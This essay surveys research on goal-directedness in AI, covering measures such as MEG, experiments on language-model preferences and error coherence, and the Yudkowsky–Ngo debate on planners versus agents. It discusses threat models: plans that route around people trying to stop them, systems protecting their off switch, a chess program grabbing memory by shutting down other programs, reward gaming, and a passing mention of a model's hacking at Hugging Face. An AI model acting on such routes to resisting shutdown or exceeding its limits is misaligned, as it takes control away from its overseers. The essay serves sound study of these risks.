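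Kosoy has proposed a fully mathematical definition. A policy has goal-directed intelligence g if, for some goal and some starting beliefs, every policy that does at least as well takes at least g more bits to describe than the goal and beliefs do. The utility function that fits the twitching robot is about as long as a description of the twitches, so the robot scores about zero. But this version counts only description length, not running time. A program that searches every possible game of chess is short, so even perfect chess would score low.

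### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalizes Dennett's idea as a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, perhaps imperfectly, than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. Utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. An observer who thinks the mouse is after the cheese still has to guess how reliably the mouse moves toward it. For each level of success, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves that level, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. With a single decision, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility).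 If β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the probability of the better action approaches 1.

The definition is:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and π′ ranges over the noisy policies for the utility function U. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. The first logarithm rewards π′ for giving high probability to what the system really does, and the second subtracts the score of a random guess. For the mouse, the results in natural logarithms are:

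| Chance of moving toward the cheese | Average log-probability under the best π′ | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |

A mouse that always flees the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, since neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the fleeing mouse a negative score instead. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. But the maximum score grows with the number of decisions, and for ten two-way choices it is 10 log 2. The score is therefore best read as an amount of evidence, and it isn't comparable between tasks of different sizes.

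The result also depends on which utility functions we allow. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so assuming it wants cheese doesn't help us predict its moves, and it scores 0. If we also allow utility functions over the mouse's own movements, one of them rewards going left, and the same mouse scores log 2. In general, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if utility can depend freely on its own actions, which is Shah's construction again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by using utility functions over other variables, such as states of the world. They add that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

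Leaving out actions only partly solves the problem, because states often record them. If "the mouse is on the left" counts as a state, the mouse that always goes left scores log 2 again. A system may also score too low if it strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure.

When the researchers don't know the utility function, they can search a class of them and report the highest score. They tried this in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, using policies that were optimal for a goal area of one to four squares. As the area grew, the score for the true goal fell, because success by accident became easier. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those were its only goal.

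MEG captures prediction much better than generalization because it scores a policy only in the situations the policy actually encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different parts of the world.

### A rival measure and an objection to both

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure goal-directedness without specifying a goal, by comparing two ways of generating policies. The first draws a policy at random from all possible policies. The second draws a random reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's goal-directedness is its probability under the second method divided by its probability under the first, so policies that do well under many different reward functions score high. In practice, they train a classifier to predict which method produced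 a policy. If the methods are equally common and the classifier assigns a 90% probability to the second, the policy scores 0.9/0.1 = 9.

In a stricter version, only a few states or transitions carry any real reward, so a good policy has to look further ahead. In 10,000 random environments with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. Optimized policies stayed put less often and kept more states within reach, which fits Turner's results on instrumental subgoals.

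Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on math problems. Some copies learned from every token and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could tell these copies apart, and it ranked them correctly by how many tokens they had learned from, even when they had been trained on a different set of problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a recognizable trace, but it gives much less support for calling that trace goal-directedness, because learning from one random token of a solution has little to do with planning for a distant reward.

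Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are weak. In one, they point out that if a grid contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to seek cheese as any other. MEG gives every policy a score of zero in that case, which seems right, since no behavior there could be evidence of cheese-seeking.

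The point about granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behavior in the maze fits all three. In another example, two mice race for the same cheese, and each one's best move depends on the other's. The diagrams behind MEG don't allow such loops, and methods from game theory that do allow them quickly require too much computation. This limitation matters for AI systems that work among people and other AIs.

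One objection to Xu and Rivera is that different networks can realize the same goal in completely different ways. In the supporting experiment, up to 1,000 small networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and classifiers that saw only the raw weights could not tell which task a network had learned. This result is suggestive, but it doesn't refute Xu and Rivera's experiment, which used activations from copies of one large model.

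Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these scores measure the fit between a system and someone's model of it. They would rather study how goal-directed behavior emerges in multi-agent simulations. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this when they call MEG a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. But the score isn't arbitrary once the variables are fixed. For someone worried that a system will protect its off switch, the state of the switch is an obvious variable to choose.

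### Do language models act on their preferences?

Most experiments on language models have measured whether their preferences are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models, in both orders, and asked each model which outcome it would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with random variation to allow for inconsistent answers.

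Larger models were more consistent. Random answers would produce a cycle like the pizza buyer's in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

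These results are good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of completeness. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they had no way to express a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treated more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but an even split could mean either indifference or a gap. Thornley's test of adding a small improvement to one option would help distinguish the two.

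The answers also had no consequences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged best. In each of 8,400 pairs of prompts, one offered an outcome the model had ranked high and the other offered one it had ranked low. Three other models compared the results without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered.

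Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better, because when they were simply urged to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The promised outcomes did have some influence, since the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. The experiment did not include the strongest models of the time, and it tested only effort on writing. Still, it is direct evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by that ranking.

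Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked between shorter and longer versions of a task, between questions to answer, and between pieces of professional work. Here too, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles. The models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Almost all the models preferred questions that led to the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything, and they avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences.

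This is better evidence than answers to hypothetical questions, but it doesn't show that the models pursue goals. They only had to name a task to get it, and nobody added an obstacle to see whether they would work around it.

Results also depend on how preferences are measured. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe a model's later actions much better than its stated preferences do. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to put numbers on a person's preferences. If the person would pay $10 for one item and $6 for another, exchanging the second for the first should be worth $4 to them. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. These were judgments about someone else's preferences, so they don't contradict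 Mazeika and colleagues, but they show that a model can rank options consistently and still be inconsistent about amounts.

### Are the errors systematic?

A system with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much of a model's error is systematic. They asked models the same question at least 30 times in most experiments and split the error into bias (the error of the typical answer) and variance (the scatter around it). Their "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong option, to 1, for a model whose errors are all scatter.

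Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were, meaning that a larger share of the error came from variance. Long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, though about equally accurate, which suggests that the trend isn't only due to harder questions taking longer. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, with a lot of noise. Averaging several answers reduced incoherence.

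Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that their definition of incoherence is not the ordinary one, and that the experiments don't support conclusions about how hard future systems will be to align. Both objections seem right. If a small model has 40 units of error from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger one has 5 of each, the larger model is better in both respects, but its error-incoherence is 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the small model.

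A scattered set of wrong answers to a physics question is also weak evidence about goals, because the model may lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that systematic error would come to dominate as models improve if developers trained them on a badly chosen objective. The case of a badly chosen objective matters most for the argument about wrong goals.

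A fairer test is to give a model a goal and then change its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a target square in grid mazes. It made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping its start and target, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in every run. When the door was removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. Arghal and colleagues could also recover a rough map of the maze and several planned moves from the model's internal activations, and its actions were mostly consistent with that map.

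Failure in such a test could mean that a model lacks ability or that it isn't using the ability it has. To tell these apart, Tom Everitt, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured what a model can do on separate parts of a task, then compared its performance on the whole task with the best that those abilities would allow. Arghal and colleagues summarize the results as showing that goal-directedness in this sense differs from performance and carries over between tasks. In both experiments the researchers supplied the goal, so the experiments show how faithfully a model pursues a goal it has been given, not whether it has any of its own.

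## Whether planning ability brings goals with it

Yudkowsky's second argument does not depend on where a system's goal comes from. He thinks that the ability to pursue a difficult goal well contains most of what makes a system dangerous. He set out this view in September 2021 in two long conversations with Ngo, moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present anything he said there as his main idea, because he was replying to one critic's questions and would have said different things in reply to other questions.

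### Problems as searches

Yudkowsky describes solving a hard problem as searching for an input whose predicted result scores highly. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, considers possible designs, predicts how each would bear traffic and wind, and looks for one that does well. Planning works the same way, with sequences of actions in place of designs. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialist cognition, meaning selecting actions or plans by their predicted results. The term doesn't refer to consequentialism, the ethical theory.

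The search may be hard to see. A cat catches mice from many different starting positions, so something about the cat is finding movements that end with a caught mouse, but no part of its brain has to compare plans during the hunt. Yudkowsky suggested that each failed hunt adjusts many small parts of the brain, and that the cat later just looks up responses that past failures have shaped toward catching the mouse. If so, someone could inspect every neuron of a cat that reliably catches mice and find no search.

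Yudkowsky also argued that the patterns that solve hard problems carry over between domains. He said it is very hard to build something that drives red cars well but can't come close to driving blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Human brains have no special region for designing cars. Evolution selected people for tasks like chipping stone tools and outwitting each other, and they used the same brains to build nuclear power plants. A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and training is likely to find a set of patterns that handles all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. He considered this the default, but avoidable in principle. With enough knowledge, he said, one could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5, but he doubted that anyone would learn to control minds so precisely in time.

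Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems is different from achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task. This is true, but it doesn't show that the AI chooses its outputs for their effects. A weather forecast makes people carry umbrellas, but the program behind it did not choose the forecast for that reason. Yudkowsky's answer is stronger when the output is a plan for changing the world, because people ask for such a plan for the effects it will have.

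### Understanding without ambition

Ngo thought people could build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less agentic. His clearest example was an AI that learns to prove theorems, perhaps by working on problems that another AI sets. It might become far better than any mathematician without acquiring goals about anything outside mathematics. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for his view, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

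Humans are both intelligent and ambitious, but Ngo attributed this to our history. Our ancestors had to survive harsh surroundings, and their societies rewarded people who sought power. Genes also carry little knowledge, so each person has to relearn most of what their parents knew. Evolution did very little to optimize the brain for science. Ngo concluded that it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days that analyzes the data very well but forgets what it is doing if it runs for a month. Hägele and colleagues later found that models' errors become more scattered the longer they work, which is consistent with this example. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He recalled a language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens, or pieces of words,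 that went on to handle about 4,000.

The two disagreed less about theorem-proving than one might expect. Yudkowsky said that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. He said a less human mathematician would still need something to direct its search, like the outer search procedure in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. But he granted that such a procedure might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself, and that his view of intelligence did not rule out a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't agentic. For example, he said, a "shallow mind" that had memorized huge numbers of proof patterns through self-play might prove the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. It might do so through memory and depth of search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

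Yudkowsky did not extend this concession to science. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and choose experiments for what their results would reveal, which is already planning. The use he had in mind for AI was also an act drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a catastrophic one, and he knew of no theorem whose proof would achieve that. Ngo hoped that AIs with limited agency could do the research needed to make later ones safe. They therefore disagreed more about whether a capable nonagent could do enough to reduce the danger from AI than about whether one could exist.

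### Finding a plan and acting on it

Ngo then proposed a system that produces plans but doesn't carry them out. Given a goal and a real or imaginary situation, it describes how to reach the goal from there. Yudkowsky replied that asking for a planner that isn't consequentialist is like asking for water that isn't wet, because a plan is a path to an outcome, whatever produced it.

Soares illustrated this with a plan for starting a company that almost always makes the person who follows it rich. Such a plan has to include ways to spot competitors, respond to them, and recover from setbacks. It will steer toward wealth no matter who or what wrote it. In the same way, an effective plan for another ambitious aim will tend to include ways around people who try to stop it.

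A plan can be goal-directed, but finding a plan, choosing to carry it out and caring about its result are separate things. A travel agent can find the best way for a client to reach a wedding without going along or caring whether the client arrives. A courier can follow a route that someone else worked out. Many people care about world peace but have no plan for achieving it.

Yudkowsky accepted that a planner for hypothetical situations was a coherent idea and would be noticeably less dangerous than an agent. But he stressed how little separates the two. If someone describes the real world to the planner and adds a line of code that executes its output, the result is the dangerous system, even though nobody has added anything that looks like caring.

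He is right that the step is short. A planner that acts, observes what happened and plans again behaves in a goal-directed way. But someone has to supply the goal and the extra line, and the planner has no reason of its own to add them. Scott Alexander makes a similar point on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by imagining a text predictor of unlimited ability that is asked what a malevolent superintelligence would do in our situation. To answer perfectly, the predictor must contain an accurate model of that superintelligence, and connecting the model to an output device would create a real one. The predictor isn't trying to make this connection, but Alexander thinks Yudkowsky fears that training could make it by accident, if behaving like the superintelligence earned more reward.

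People already turn predictors into agents deliberately. In a discussion of *On Goal-Models*, a commenter describes a model that learns to predict recordings of Atari games. A user can ask the model which moves to expect from a player who eventually wins, then play those moves. This makes a decent agent whose goal comes from the user's question, although the system has no utility or reward function.

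Yudkowsky's warning is about the plan, however, and doesn't require the planner to be an agent. When Shah drafted a summary of the dialogue, Yudkowsky objected to a sentence about whether any "agent" had wanted the goal, and said he would rather do without the word. Instructions for building molecular machines might be far too long and complicated for any human to check. If they served the wrong goal, following them could kill everyone even if the planner wanted nothing.

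Shah agreed that plans with a very large impact require this kind of reasoning. But he thought that leaving the execution to people would raise the level of intelligence at which a mistake becomes fatal, because the plan would have to be so complicated that people couldn't see where it led. Yudkowsky thought this would help very little, since plans too weak to do great harm would also be too weak to save the world. Shah's argument seems stronger for systems somewhat above human level, because people can often check a solution they couldn't have found, and they can refuse to follow a plan they don't understand. That protection weakens as plans get longer and as competitors become willing to follow them without reading them.

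### The Google Maps example

In his discussion with Kosoy, Shah gave Google Maps as a real example of a planner. It finds a route, and a person follows it to their destination. The program doesn't gather resources or resist shutdown. Shah thought more capable planners might not either, depending on how they find their plans.

Kosoy thought the Google Maps example was irrelevant because Google Maps works strictly within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system builds its own sophisticated model of the world from little prior knowledge, and Kosoy thought that a reliable defense against hostile AIs would need this ability. Any such model will imply that resources and survival are useful for most goals. Kosoy also didn't think it matters much who executes the plan. If people follow a plan without understanding it, they are in effect an extension of the AI, and if they do understand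 it, they might as well let the AI carry it out.

Google Maps shows that a system can find plans without carrying them out or caring about them. Kosoy gives a good reason not to generalize from it, but that reason mostly concerns what the plans contain, not whether the planner has goals. A route planner with a full model of the world might find that the fastest way to the airport involves tricking the police into closing the road to everyone else. The planner can find this plan without wanting to reach the airport, because all it needs is a rule that scores plans solely by travel time. That rule also gives it no reason to stop anyone from switching it off between requests. A general planner could therefore recommend instrumental subgoals without pursuing any.

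### Whether nonagents could compete

Even if capable nonagents are possible, people may prefer to build agents. Shah discussed this possibility in a 2019 post, *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* People want AI to help them achieve their goals, so building systems that pursue goals seems natural. Shah pointed out that only the person and the AI together need to be goal-directed. For instance, the person might decide each day what the AI should do, and the AI might plan no further than that day. But the more capable the AI becomes, the more people gain by leaving decisions to it. Shah later told Kosoy that he had become more inclined to expect goal-directed systems, because he now thought deep reinforcement learning was more likely to produce general AI.

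Agents also save time, since they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that they would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run will learn faster than one that only answers questions. Kosoy doubted that systems which plan by imitating people could keep up. An AI that plans directly may need less ability to gain a decisive advantage than another AI needs to imitate people quickly and accurately.

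Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues nevertheless proposed building an AI that is not an agent. Their "Scientist AI" (2025) has one part that forms theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts track their uncertainty to avoid overconfident answers. Scientists could use the system in research, and developers could use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high.

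The guardrail is a good answer to part of the efficiency argument because it works alongside agents without having to replace them. But it has to understand what they are doing, and developers have to accept the delay. Yudkowsky's point about experiments applies to the proposal's use in research. Scientist AI could suggest an informative experiment without performing it, but the work would then go only as fast as the people in the laboratory.

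An essay on LessWrong, *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, suggests building agents with preferences about how they act or about only part of the world. Its example starts with a trading program designed only to maximize profit. A second program could copy every legal trade the first would make, and make no trade whenever the first would break the law. The second program's utility function scores actions, as in Shah's construction, but it describes a system that someone might want to buy.

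Yudkowsky had told Ngo that he distrusts rules about actions because the world is complicated. Achieving even a simple aim can take complicated behavior, so a rulebook for it would need a vast number of instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that". The trading program mostly avoids this problem, because a search for profit still finds the trades and the rule only blocks some of them. The investor and programmer Jaan Tallinn, commenting on the dialogue, added that people prefer to deal with rule-followers because they are easier to trust, and accept some loss of competence in return.

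According to the LessWrong essay, restricted agents are harder to train. For example, it is much easier to train a trading agent for profit than for legality, because profit is known every day, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train an unrestricted agent first and then train another to imitate it within the rules, but this might roughly double the expense, and it would not help if the unrestricted agent were powerful enough to do serious harm during its own training. The essay also discusses MONA, a training method that rewards a system for its current step and for an overseer's opinion of that step, but not for later results. This gives the system less reason to game its reward through a series of steps. The essay predicts that AI companies will prefer restricted agents while they depend on customers' trust, but that this preference could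 weaken in a race to superintelligence.

The essay's example of a limited domain is a chess program, which plays far better than any human but considers only legal moves and never tries to hack its way out of the game. A comment under Shah's 2018 post describes how even this could go wrong. Chess programs use a lot of memory to look ahead, and when a computer runs out of memory, its operating system may shut down other programs to free some. A chess program in training could therefore learn to search very widely early in the game, because this shuts down other programs and leaves it more memory for better play later. It would do so without representing those programs at all. The scenario depends on details of the software, and a cap on memory would prevent it, but it shows that limiting a program's moves doesn't guarantee that its effects will be limited.

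The restricted trader and the chess program are agents with narrow aims. They show that an agent can be useful without wanting to reshape the world. This is weaker than the claim that a highly capable system need not be an agent.

### The evidence from mathematics

Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreement on theorem-proving, so mathematics is a good place to compare their expectations with what happened. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

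Claude worked on the proof with Alpöge. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's own account, in which he started with an easier setting and steered toward one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Alpöge also tried to produce a version that people could read, but *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that it passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

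Some AI systems that do mathematics are specialized rather than general-purpose. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method and trained by attempting proofs in Lean. This is close to what Yudkowsky had described, with a search procedure guiding the system. Like a chess program, AlphaProof steers toward an outcome, but only within a formal system.

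Claude is harder to classify. Developers train such models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and working programs. When a model tries a series of steps because each might help complete a proof, it is acting as an agent during that task. But Alpöge supplied the goal, and the proof is not evidence that Claude cared about the Riemann hypothesis for its own sake. It is unclear whether a system that pursues whatever goal it is given, but has no lasting goal of its own, should count as an agent.

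The unreadable proof is not the work of the shallow mind Yudkowsky imagined, because that mind learned only mathematics, and Claude also writes software and answers questions on almost any subject. The car comparison therefore looks right about abilities, since general-purpose models learned advanced mathematics along with many other skills, including the hacking that OpenAI's model did at Hugging Face. Yudkowsky also suspected that making models like GPT-3 larger would not be enough to produce general intelligence. The later models don't settle that, because developers made them larger and also added reinforcement learning.

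Ngo can point out that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for 167 years, without trying to seize power. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, who had expected theorem-proving to lead to that danger more slowly than other work. A system trained only on mathematics that could match Claude's result would be much better evidence for Ngo. AlphaProof was fairly close to such a system for competition problems, but a general-purpose model and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis.
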